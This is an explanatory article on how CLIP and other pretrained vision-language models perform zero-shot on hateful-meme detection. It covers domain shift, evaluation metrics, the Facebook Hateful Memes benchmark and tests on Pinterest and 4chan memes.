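# Zero-Shot Use of Pretrained Vision and Language Models on Memes and Other Internet Content: Domain Shift and Reliability Failures

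## Pretrained models, memes and the meaning of domain shift

Online platforms use machine learning models to find posts that break their rules on hate speech, harassment and other harmful content. The older way to build such a model is to collect thousands of posts, have people label each one, and train on the result. Developers can now instead take a large model that someone else has trained on general images and text, describe the rule in words, and ask whether a post breaks it. This is called zero-shot use, which means applying a model to a task with only instructions or label names, and no examples or training for that task. It is cheap and quick, and it works well on many tasks. Memes, slang and much other online content are harder, partly because they differ from the models' training data. Researchers call this domain shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model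 and the data it is used on in practice.

### How a general model comes to judge posts

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training, in which it learns from a large body of data not gathered for any particular task. For models that handle images, much of this data consists of images from web pages paired with nearby text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image and a piece of text match. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly frequent words and phrases from English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The model learned to predict which text belonged with which image, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

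CLIP can also classify images by scoring how well they match different texts. A moderator writes one short text per label, such as "a hateful meme" and "a harmless meme", and picks the one CLIP scores as the better match. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of objects, this method reached 76.2% accuracy, level with an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. Accuracy depends partly on how the labels are worded. The texts in CLIP's training data were usually full sentences describing the image, so a bare label differs from what the model was trained on. This small mismatch lowered accuracy even on ordinary photographs, and Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a" in front of each label.

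Here, a vision-language model (VLM) is a model that takes images and text as input and answers in words. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a fairly typical recent design. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), one component turns the image into numerical features, a small connecting network converts these into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. Pretraining covers about 2.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text or image), and further stages teach the model to follow instructions and to reason. The data come largely from the web, but the team had another model rewrite image captions to describe objects, their attributes and their layout more fully. It also filtered out web documents in categories it judged harmful or of low value, including advertising and clickbait. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical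 Report* (2026) lists similar sources for another open model, among them Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs. That model's developers discarded images from web pages if they had extreme proportions, which probably removed some long screenshots of chats. These choices are sensible for a general assistant, but captions that list what is in a picture, though good training for describing pictures, may be poor training for understanding jokes.

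A VLM classifies a meme in response to a written prompt, and Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of that prompt in *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection*. The basic version instructs the model to choose one of two labels and shows the answer format. It contains no example meme, so the use is still zero-shot. Longer versions add a one-line definition of each label, the meme's text as extracted by optical character recognition (OCR) software, or both. Half of the prompts also request an explanation of at most 30 words. A chat-style model can reply with any text, and some of the models gave irrelevant answers. Researchers must decide whether to count such replies as errors or exclude them, which can change the final score. This problem doesn't arise with CLIP, because it returns a number for every label.

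These methods all use an off-the-shelf model, one whose weights (the numbers set during training) stay as the developer released them. Someone with labelled posts has two common alternatives. Few-shot prompting puts some labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of a single task, which changes the weights.

### What makes a meme unlike a captioned photograph

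Researchers define memes more or less broadly. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018) defines a meme as a family of variants of an image, video or phrase that share a theme and that many users spread. *Semantic Search of Memes on Twitter* (2020) counts only pictures with humorous overlaid text, and only if the picture and text together refer to news or popular culture. A racist slogan over a stock photo, with no joke in it, would not meet the stricter definition, but a moderator would want to find it.

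Overlaid text alone sets memes apart from most of CLIP's training pairs. A news photograph's caption is separate from the picture and describes it. A model has to read a meme's words from the image itself, and they seldom describe what the image shows. *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes* (2025) includes a meme that a literal caption might describe as "colored trashcans". The meme means that the poster's teammates in a video game are garbage, however fancy their characters' outfits.

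Many memes also reuse a template, a stock picture or phrase with its own meaning that each poster adapts. *A Template Is All You Meme* (Bates, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of *Is This a Pigeon?*, in which a cartoon man mistakes a butterfly for a pigeon. The template means that somebody is misreading something because of a limited view of the world. Posters label the man and the butterfly to show who is misreading what. One version mocks language researchers who think they can use ChatGPT to generate data, and another reverses the roles, with ChatGPT exploiting the researchers for data. A viewer who doesn't know the template sees only a man, an insect and some labels. OCR helps only partly, because posters sometimes paste a second picture over the template instead of writing a word.

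Bates and colleagues gathered 5,220 templates and 49,531 examples from Know Your Meme, a user-written encyclopedia. Templates change meaning over time, which is one reason such a resource needs constant updating. Pepe the Frog, for example, began as something like an emoticon and later became a symbol of the American alt-right as well. Not every meme has a template. The team matched its templates against four research datasets and inspected the closest pairs by hand. Depending on the dataset, between 17% and 50% of these pairs were unrelated, either because the matching had failed or because the images used no template in the collection.

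Irony also changes what a meme's words mean. "Thanks for all the help" is sincere over a photograph of a friend carrying boxes and sarcastic over a cat asleep on a keyboard. Over a caricature of an ethnic minority, the same polite words insult the whole group. A model that scores the text alone will get at least one of these wrong. Sharma and Patil (2026) write in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* that a meme is "rarely the sum of an image and a caption", and that one word, a gesture or a symbol in the background can reverse the meaning of everything else. This is a problem for models that compress a whole image into one summary, since the decisive detail may take up a tiny part of the picture.

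### Three ways for the data to change

Let *x* stand for a post, with its image and text, and *y* for its correct label under some rule, hateful or harmless. A set of labelled posts is then a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting a given post with a given label. This can be factored in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by the factor that changes between training and use. In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. People post different things, but any given post would still get the same label. In label shift, P(y) changes, here the share of posts that are hateful, but hateful and harmless posts each look the same as before. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same post now has a different correct label.

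New formats are the typical internet case of a change in P(x). Facebook released a research dataset of hateful and harmless memes with their text already transcribed. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, then collected memes from Pinterest, which came without transcriptions and included screenshots of conversations and text on plain backgrounds. A hateful screenshot looks different from the usual kind of hateful meme but is just as hateful.

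The same Facebook dataset shows how P(y) can change. *The Hateful Memes Challenge Next Move* (2022) reports that the dataset's test set is half hateful and half harmless. On an ordinary platform, the prevalence of hate, its share of all posts, is far lower. A model that moves from the benchmark to the platform therefore loses precision, even if every meme is of a familiar type, because there are many more harmless posts to flag by mistake for each hateful one.

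The clearest example of a shift in P(y|x) is a slur reclaimed by the group it insults. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati, et al., 2025) describes how the same expression can be hate speech in one setting and a gesture of solidarity in another. A model that learned its labels from the wider society will flag the post in both. A platform can also cause this kind of shift by rewriting its rules, which immediately changes the correct labels for the same posts.

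Concept shift is the hardest of these for any system that learns from data, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out, because the change happens outside the learning process and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean. In the extreme case, every label flips and a perfect model becomes wrong about everything. Zero-shot use can partly address this because the rule is in the prompt, so the user can restate it without retraining, although the model may not apply the new wording.

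The categories are harder to separate in practice than in the formulas. A change in prevalence also changes P(y|x) for ambiguous posts. If hate becomes rarer, a phrase that both hateful and harmless posters use becomes more likely to be harmless, even if the labeling rule stays the same. The category also depends on what *x* includes. Moderation models often receive only the post, but if the input also included who was posting and to whom, the reclaimed slur would no longer be the same input with two labels, and the problem would become one of unfamiliar inputs.

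### Why "out of domain" is hard to establish

One can easily check a model trained on a single labelled dataset for domain shift by comparing that dataset with the new posts, but it is often unclear what would count as new to a model trained on much of the web. Radford and colleagues called it naive to hope that a large and varied training set makes all data familiar. Their model, CLIP, reached only 88% accuracy on handwritten digits, less than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels, and when they searched its training images, they found almost none that resembled the digits.

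The opposite mistake is to assume a model can handle unfamiliar content when it has seen plenty of similar content in training. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined CLIP's success on drawings, paintings and sketches, which researchers had treated as a test of unfamiliar styles. They sorted about 200 million images from LAION and found that at least 7.9%, some 16 million, were such renditions. They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images only and another on an equally large random sample. The two did about equally well on natural images, but on renditions the model trained only on natural images scored 17.8% and the other 39.6%, which suggests that much of CLIP's apparent generalisation came from having seen renditions in training.

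Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with memes, and it would be harder to do. Mayilvahanan and colleagues put images that consist mainly of text, or that mix photographs with graphic elements, in an "ambiguous" class, which presumably included most memes. This class held between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the collection, depending on how strict the sorting was. A search for duplicates would not show whether a model had trained on similar memes. Radford and colleagues could rule out any overlap between CLIP's training data and Facebook's meme benchmark because the benchmark was newer, but the training data may still have contained thousands of older memes in the same style.

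With more recent models, even this kind of check is often impossible. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar images, had to restrict its overlap analysis to models whose developers publish what they trained on. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that training now runs in several stages, each with its own data, so an input can be familiar from one stage but unlike anything in another. A meme format might be common in the pretraining data while the request to judge it under a two-page policy resembles nothing in the later instruction training. The model would then fail at following the instruction, and more memes in pretraining would not help. Most researchers therefore make a more modest comparison, running one model on two collections of posts and reporting the difference in score.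 A drop shows that the second collection is harder for the model, but not that its training data contained nothing similar.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a model judges 1,000 memes, half of them hateful. It catches 400 of the hateful ones and flags 50 harmless ones by mistake.

| | Model flags it | Model passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless | 50 | 450 | 500 |

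The 50 harmless memes that the model flags are false positives, and the 100 hateful memes that it misses are false negatives. Recall is the share of hateful memes that the model flags, 400 of 500, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged memes that are hateful, 400 of 450, or 88.9%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, 850 of 1,000, or 85%. Hartmann and colleagues instead use error rates, calling a high false positive rate over-moderation (here the rate is 50 of 500 harmless memes, or 10%) and a high false negative rate under-moderation (here 100 of 500 hateful memes, or 20%).

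F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low. It is 0.84 for the hateful class and 0.86 for the harmless class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.85. It penalizes a model that ignores one class more than accuracy does. A model that labelled every meme hateful would have perfect recall for the hateful class and 50% accuracy on this set, but its F1 for the harmless class would be zero and its macro-F1 only 0.33.

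Unlike these figures, AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a post, provided the model gives each post a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If a chat-style model only answers "hateful" or "harmless", AUROC with ties counted as half is just the average of the two classes' recall. In the example that is (80% + 90%) / 2, or 0.85, the same as the accuracy because the classes are of equal size. AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

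### From score to decision

On a platform, the model's score is the first step in moderating a post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers. Platforms usually act automatically on posts that score above a high threshold and send those in a band below it to human review. The threshold is a policy choice. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali's *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). Such a change reduces wrongful removals but lets more violations through, even though the model stays the same. Human reviewers can also work from a ranked queue, as in the simulation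 in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), where moderators read the highest-scoring posts first and continue down the list for as long as their hours allow. Users whose posts are removed can appeal. In the European Union, Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act (text from the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints, which platforms may not decide by automated means alone. Appeals also provide some evidence about errors, though *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) cautions against using them to estimate an error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Since each reversal is a mistake that the platform concedes, the number of reversals is a minimum for wrongful removals. These appeals do not reveal how many hateful posts the model missed, since those usually come to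 light only when somebody reports them.

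## CLIP on Facebook's Hateful Memes benchmark

Facebook researchers published the Hateful Memes benchmark in 2020, the year before OpenAI released CLIP. CLIP's developers included the benchmark in their zero-shot tests, which provided an early score for an off-the-shelf model that had not been trained to judge such content. Later systems score much higher on the same memes, and researchers have studied the reasons for CLIP's weak result in unusual detail.

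### How Facebook built the benchmark

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) set out to make a test that no model could pass using only the text or only the image. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and non-meme images left 162,000. Annotators then removed memes that were not in English or that broke other rules, for instance by calling for violence. They also removed memes containing slurs, because a slur reveals the answer without the image. About 46,000 memes remained. To avoid licensing problems, annotators looked for a Getty Images stock photo that preserved each meme's meaning and rebuilt the meme on it with the original words. They discarded the meme if they found no suitable photo. They spent an average of 27 minutes per finished meme.

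A meme counted as hateful if it attacked people, directly or indirectly, for a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Dehumanizing comparisons, claims of inferiority and mockery of hate crimes all qualified. Attacking a terrorist group or insulting a celebrity on other grounds did not count, but equating a terrorist group with an ethnicity did. Applying the definition therefore takes some knowledge of the world. Kiela and colleagues describe the agreement between annotators as moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.684.

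For each hateful meme, annotators then tried to make a benign confounder, a harmless meme that differs from the hateful one only in its picture or only in its text. Kiela and colleagues illustrate this with a merely unkind example that is not in the dataset. Over a photograph of a skunk, the words "love the way you smell today" are an insult. Over a photograph of roses, the same words are a compliment. If the skunk stays and the text becomes "skunks have a very particular smell", the meme is just a statement about skunks. A model that reads only the text receives identical input for the skunk and the roses, so it has to give both the same answer and get one of them wrong. A model that sees only the picture has the same trouble with the two skunks. (The names of the two types vary. Kiela and colleagues call a meme with a new picture an image confounder, but *A Multimodal Framework for the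 Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) uses that term when the picture stays the same.)

The dataset has 10,000 memes: 8,500 for training, 500 for development (checking a model while building it) and 1,000 for testing. In the development and test sets, 40% of the memes are hateful only through the combination of picture and text, and 10% are hateful in the picture or the text alone, nearly always the text. Another 40% are confounders, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. For a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Facebook added "unseen" sets, with 540 development and 2,000 test memes according to *Hate-CLIPper* (2022). The organizers chose some of the new confounders because the model VisualBERT had misclassified them, so scores on the different sets are not strictly comparable.

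A separate group of annotators, trained but not expert, matched the test labels 84.7% of the time. Kiela and colleagues fine-tuned eleven models on the training set, and the best reached 69.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.754. The two models given only the picture had AUROCs of 0.537 and 0.577, not far above chance. BERT, a language model given only the text, scored 0.690. Averaging the outputs of a picture model and a text model was barely better, at 0.693. Only models that combined picture and text at an earlier stage did clearly better.

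### How CLIP turns a meme into a score

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a short text. A further step converts both lists into vectors of equal length in a shared space. In the version that Radford and colleagues used for their main results, each vector has 768 numbers, so an entire meme, including any words in it, becomes 768 numbers. The similarity between an image vector *v* and a text vector *t* is the cosine of the angle between them:

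cos(*v*, *t*) = *v* · *t* / (‖*v*‖ ‖*t*‖)

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In training, CLIP processes 32,768 image-text pairs at a time and computes the similarity of every image to every text. The training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lower that of the roughly 1.07 billion false ones, which is why researchers call it contrastive. For image *i*, the quantity to minimize is

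−log [ exp(cos(*v*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*v*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ)/τ) ]

This term is small if the image's own caption scores far above all the other captions in the batch. A second term compares each caption with the images in the same way, and the loss is the average of the two. CLIP also learns the temperature τ, which controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss.

To classify an image, CLIP computes its similarity to each label's prompt, and a softmax turns these similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

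P(label *k*) = exp(cos(*v*, *t*ₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*v*, *t*ⱼ)/τ)

Kirk and colleagues, for example, used the prompts "a meme" and "a hatespeech meme". The table below applies them to the skunk and the roses, using invented similarities and 1/τ = 100, the largest value CLIP's developers allowed.

| Picture behind "love the way you smell today" | Similarity to "a meme" | Similarity to "a hatespeech meme" | Probability of the second label |
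|---|---|---|---|
| Skunk | 0.240 | 0.250 | e²⁵ / (e²⁴ + e²⁵) = 73% |
| Roses | 0.242 | 0.248 | e²⁴·⁸ / (e²⁴·² + e²⁴·⁸) = 65% |

In this example, CLIP flags both memes. They have the same words and layout, and swapping the skunk for roses changes each similarity only slightly. CLIP would classify both correctly only if the swap reversed the order of the two similarities.

With two labels, the formula depends on the meme only through *v* · (*t*₂ − *t*₁), where the vectors *v*, *t*₁ and *t*₂ have length 1 and *t*₂ belongs to the hateful label. CLIP therefore ranks all memes by how far their vectors point in the direction *t*₂ − *t*₁, which depends only on the wording of the two prompts. The temperature doesn't affect the ranking or AUROC.

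The softmax also divides all the probability among the supplied labels, even if none of them fits. For example, when Radford and colleagues classified photographs of faces with labels that included "criminal" and "animal", CLIP gave 35.0% of children aged three to nine a crime-related or non-human label. Adding the label "child" reduced this share to 4.3%.

### The zero-shot score and later results

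Radford and colleagues report a zero-shot AUROC of 0.633 on the 500 development memes. HyperAI's leaderboard *Meme Classification On Hateful Memes* lists 0.661 and credits the same paper. *Flamingo* (2022), which describes a vision-language model from DeepMind, also gives 0.661. Flamingo's own fine-tuned result is for the 1,000-meme test set, so 0.661 may be CLIP's score on that set. The discrepancy is not important because, with only 500 memes, the 95% margin of error on 0.633 is about 0.05 either way.

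This was a respectable result in 2021. The best of the 56 other image models that Radford and colleagues tested reached only 0.586, even with a classifier trained on the benchmark's labels. BERT, fine-tuned on transcripts of the memes' text, scored 0.651 on the same 500 memes. CLIP was not trained on the benchmark and had to read the words from the image.

Models trained on the benchmark's training set soon scored much higher, as the table shows. The scores come from different test sets, so small differences between them mean little.

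| System | Training on the benchmark | AUROC | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 2021 | None | 0.633 | | Radford and colleagues |
| CLIP, 2021 | Linear classifier on fixed features | 0.773 | | Radford and colleagues |
| Competition winner, 2020 | Fine-tuned | 0.845 | 73.2% | HyperAI |
| Flamingo, 2022 | 32 examples in the prompt | 0.700 | | *Flamingo* |
| Flamingo, 2022 | Fine-tuned | 0.866 | | *Flamingo* |
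| Qwen2-VL-7B, 2025 | Fine-tuned in two stages | 0.911 | 82.1% | HyperAI |
| Human annotators, 2020 | Four hours of instruction | | 84.7% | Kiela and colleagues |

Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 system in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*. They started from Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM that scored 0.719 zero-shot in their tests. They first fine-tuned it to give the right label, then froze it and trained a small network on top. For every training meme, the system looked up a similar meme with the same label and a similar one with the opposite label, and training moved the first closer to the training meme and the second further away. This targets lookalikes such as benign confounders. The system's accuracy is within three points of the human annotators', on a task where annotators often disagree.

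The gains from fine-tuning depend on training memes that resemble the test memes. Mei and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, another open VLM, which scored 0.637 zero-shot on Hateful Memes and 0.852 after ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it instead on HarMeme, a dataset of political memes about COVID-19, it scored 0.638 on Hateful Memes, almost the same as its zero-shot score. Radford and colleagues had found a similar pattern with photographs. Training a classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on seven other collections fell slightly. A fine-tuned model's benchmark score can therefore be as poor a guide to its performance on new memes as a zero-shot model's score on photographs.

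In late 2026, the original CLIP with two prompts is not a realistic choice for moderation, so its score is mainly of historical interest. Its failures are still worth understanding, partly because CLIP is simple enough to analyze component by component and partly because some later VLMs, including LLaVA, use its image encoder.

### Why the zero-shot score was low

For the result in the table's second row, Radford and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a logistic regression on its image features, taken just before the last step into the shared space. AUROC rose from 0.633 to 0.773. Logistic regression ranks memes along one direction, as the zero-shot method does, but it learns that direction from labelled memes instead of taking it from two prompts. So CLIP's features already contained much information about which memes were hateful, and the zero-shot method used it poorly. Some of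 the gain may come from the classifier learning quirks of this dataset.

Making CLIP larger did not fix the problem with the prompts. Across three versions of increasing size, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 62.2% to 70.5%, while AUROC on Hateful Memes fell from 0.611 to 0.583 and then rose to 0.589.

#### Captions that describe the picture

CLIP learned the meaning of its prompts from mostly descriptive captions. People who post hateful memes presumably seldom caption them "a hateful meme", so CLIP had little chance to learn what such a phrase refers to. The benchmark adds to the difficulty because its text confounders are often literal descriptions. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that replacing the text with a description of the image was enough to make most of the hateful memes harmless. CLIP's training prepared it well to match "skunks have a very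 particular smell" to a skunk, but gave it much less practice with a sentence that is insulting because it doesn't describe the skunk.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A direct test would be to train two copies of CLIP on the same memes, one with literal captions and one with captions that explain the joke, and compare their zero-shot scores.

#### Text in the image

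*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) gives more direct evidence that CLIP relies on visible text. It examined LAION-2B, where about half of the images contain text and about 30% of the words in captions also appear in the image. A model can match many of these images to their captions by reading the text, without recognizing anything else in the picture. Visible text was the dominant factor in the similarity scores of the released CLIP models that the researchers checked. They also trained new models on subsets with many captions that repeat text from the image, and these models acquired the same bias and learned worse image representations.

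CLIP relies most on a meme's words, which stay the same when a confounder changes only the picture. That would explain why it fails to separate the skunk from the roses. But CLIP could hardly do the task if it couldn't read. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports that a CLIP classifier given only the image did much better than one given only the text, probably because the image contains the text anyway. CLIP also reads some kinds of text better than others. Radford and colleagues found that it did best on digitally rendered words, the usual kind in memes, but got only 51.0% of photographed street numbers right.

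CLIP's 0.633 is also close to the 0.651 that BERT reached using only the text. This is what one would expect if CLIP relied mostly on the memes' text, although two models can get similar scores for different reasons.

#### One vector for the whole image

CLIP has to encode a meme's decisive detail in the same vector as the rest of the meme. Radford and colleagues tested how well CLIP distinguishes details in 515 images from surveillance cameras. CLIP chose the right description 91.8% of the time when the alternatives were clearly different. When they added a near miss, such as a parking lot with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP picked the near miss 40.7% of the time. Its answers were close to random when it had to detect whether a small feature was present, such as a person standing in the corner.

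The best evidence for memes comes from *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023), which introduced the lookup method that Mei and colleagues later applied to VLMs. A fine-tuned CLIP system classified 16 of 24 confounder memes correctly (66.7%), and the new training raised this to 20 (83.3%). The training also sharply reduced the similarity between hateful memes and their confounders, which suggests that the original vectors were too close together. The sample is tiny, and the improvement also counts against the strongest version of this explanation. If the small network on top could learn to tell the memes apart, the image vector still contained the decisive detail but gave it too little weight.

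#### How often a concept appears in pretraining

Researchers have tested one further explanation on a much larger scale, though not on memes. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, asked whether CLIP does well on a concept because it has seen many examples of it. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly objects, scenes and actions. For each one they searched the captions of the pretraining data for the word and used an image-tagging model to search the pictures, then counted the pairs in which both matched. They did this for several pretraining datasets and compared the counts with the scores of ten CLIP models. (They found a similar pattern in 24 models that generate images.)

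The relationship was roughly

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(number of examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of points, *b*. For instance, if going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a concept adds five points, the next five points take another 90,000 examples. Common concepts are also more likely to have near-copies of the test images in the training data, which could also explain the relationship. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets, out of 200 million, and trained again. Scores fell a lot, but the relationship remained. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

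More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on a test of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and eggnog, than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for the more capable models.

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) compared individual ImageNet classes and found only a weak correlation between a class's frequency and CLIP's accuracy on it. CLIP did well on some rare classes. This is compatible with the result from Udandarao and colleagues, who averaged over groups of concepts with similar frequencies, which hides the differences within each group. Frequency may predict CLIP's average accuracy on rare concepts, but it is a poor predictor of accuracy on any particular one.

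Other research tests combinations of objects, which matter more for memes. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP handled object combinations that were absent from its training data almost as well as familiar ones, and that the frequency of the individual objects predicted its performance on both. This suggests that CLIP learns objects separately and can recognize them in new combinations.

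Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a less encouraging conclusion. They measured how much more often two words share a caption than chance would predict:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

If two words each appear in 1% of captions, chance would put them together in 0.01%. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, that is 10 times as often as chance predicts, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 10. Because PMI accounts for the frequency of each word, a pair doesn't get a low score just because its words are rare. Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images of object pairs and asked CLIP to name one of the two objects. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Larger versions of CLIP narrowed the gap only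 slightly.

They then pasted a small picture of something else, no more than a tenth of the photograph's size, into real ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on the main object was about 10 points lower when the pasted object rarely appears with it. Many memes look rather like these edited photographs. Fine-tuning CLIP on the edited photographs cut the gap to one point on new images of the same kind, but made almost no difference on the generated ones.

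These studies don't show that rare templates and coded symbols cause the same problem as wormsnakes, though it is reasonable to expect that they do. The tests measure whether a model can identify what is in a picture, and a model can do that and still misjudge the meme. CLIP could recognize the skunk, read every word and have thousands of examples of both in its training data without recognizing that together they form an insult.

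## Benchmark memes compared with memes collected from the web

Every meme in Facebook's benchmark has white lettering in the same font over a stock photo and comes with an exact transcript of its text. Memes posted online are much messier, so a detector that does well on the benchmark may do badly on them. Researchers have checked this by training detectors on one meme collection and testing them on another.

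### Facebook's models on Pinterest memes

Kirk and colleagues collected memes from Pinterest in March and April 2021 and labelled them by search term. Memes found with "sexist", "offensive", "vulgar" or one of several sexual slurs counted as hateful, and memes found with words such as "funny", "cute" or "food" counted as harmless. After removing duplicates, they had 2,840 memes, 37% of them labelled hateful. Pinterest blocks searches for racist memes, so the hateful group probably contained much less racism than the one in Facebook's benchmark.

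These labels are rough. When the team hand-checked 50 memes from each group, they agreed with 80% of the hateful labels and 94% of the harmless ones. At those rates, even a perfect detector would get an F1 of about 0.84.

For the test, they drew a sample to match a Facebook development set of 540 memes, 37% of them hateful. They ran five of Facebook's baseline models, all trained on the benchmark, along with zero-shot CLIP and a linear classifier they had trained on CLIP's image features for Facebook's memes. None of the models was trained on Pinterest memes. The table gives F1 for the hateful class.

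| Model | Input | Facebook memes, exact text | Facebook memes, OCR text | Pinterest memes, OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concat BERT | Image and text | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| Late Fusion | Image and text | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| MMBT-Grid | Image and text | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Text BERT | Text | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Image-Grid | Image | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Image | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.543 |
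| CLIP, linear classifier | Image | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

Two of the three models that combine image and text did clearly worse on the Pinterest memes than on the benchmark. Kirk and colleagues write in their discussion that all three did worse, but their table shows a slightly higher score for MMBT-Grid. The scores of both CLIP models changed little, which they attribute to CLIP's pretraining on internet data.

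Zero-shot CLIP's stable F1 is compatible with it being nearly useless on both collections. A detector that flagged every meme would have 100% recall and 37% precision, for an F1 of 0.54, and CLIP scored about that on each collection. This baseline also makes Image-Grid's improvement less impressive, because a model that flags few memes can raise its F1 just by flagging more of them. AUROC would have been a better measure.

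### OCR errors and unfamiliar formats

Kirk and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower scores. One is that OCR garbles the text, and the other is that Pinterest has kinds of memes that the benchmark lacks. Their evidence for the OCR explanation is better.

The table's first two score columns use the same memes and labels and differ only in the source of the text, so any loss between them must come from OCR. Text BERT lost 0.088, and the three combined models lost between 0.028 and 0.068. OCR accounted for Text BERT's whole decline, since the model did no worse on Pinterest memes than on Facebook memes with OCR text.

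Domain shift also affects OCR. The team tested three OCR programs on 100 memes from each collection, comparing the output with text typed by hand on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They also tried two ways of cleaning up the images first, one designed for Facebook's white lettering and one for Pinterest, where the text often sits outside the picture on a plain background. With the Pinterest settings, EasyOCR scored 0.67 on Pinterest memes and 0.32 on Facebook's. With the Facebook settings, it scored 0.30 on Pinterest memes and 0.53 on Facebook's. The classification test used Tesseract, which had done worse than EasyOCR on Pinterest memes, so better OCR might have recovered some of the lost performance.

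The team trained a small classifier to sort memes into three types. It classified 77.3% of the Pinterest memes as traditional (a picture with text), 15.3% as text only, and 7.4% as screenshots, for example of conversations. The benchmark has only traditional memes. A model that learned to combine a photograph with a caption can apply little of what it learned to a screenshot of a chat, so the other two formats plausibly cause errors.

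However, the scores don't test this. The formats change between the second and third score columns, but so do the topics, the labels and probably the amount of OCR noise. Concat BERT and Late Fusion each lost 0.094 at this step, and any of these changes could be responsible. If the sample of 540 had the same mix as the full collection, it contained only about 40 screenshots and 83 text-only memes. A better test would be to label the memes by hand, correct their text and report a separate score for each format.

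### Memes from 4chan

In *Feels Bad Man*, Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned UNITER, a model that had done well in Facebook's competition, on the benchmark's 8,500 training memes. They then tested it on 1,751 memes, 750 of them hateful, from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum where far-right content is common. Its AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance. Recall was 24%, or about 180 of the 750 hateful memes, and precision was 54%, compared with 43% for flagging memes at random. OCR errors can't explain these results, because the researchers corrected the OCR text by hand.

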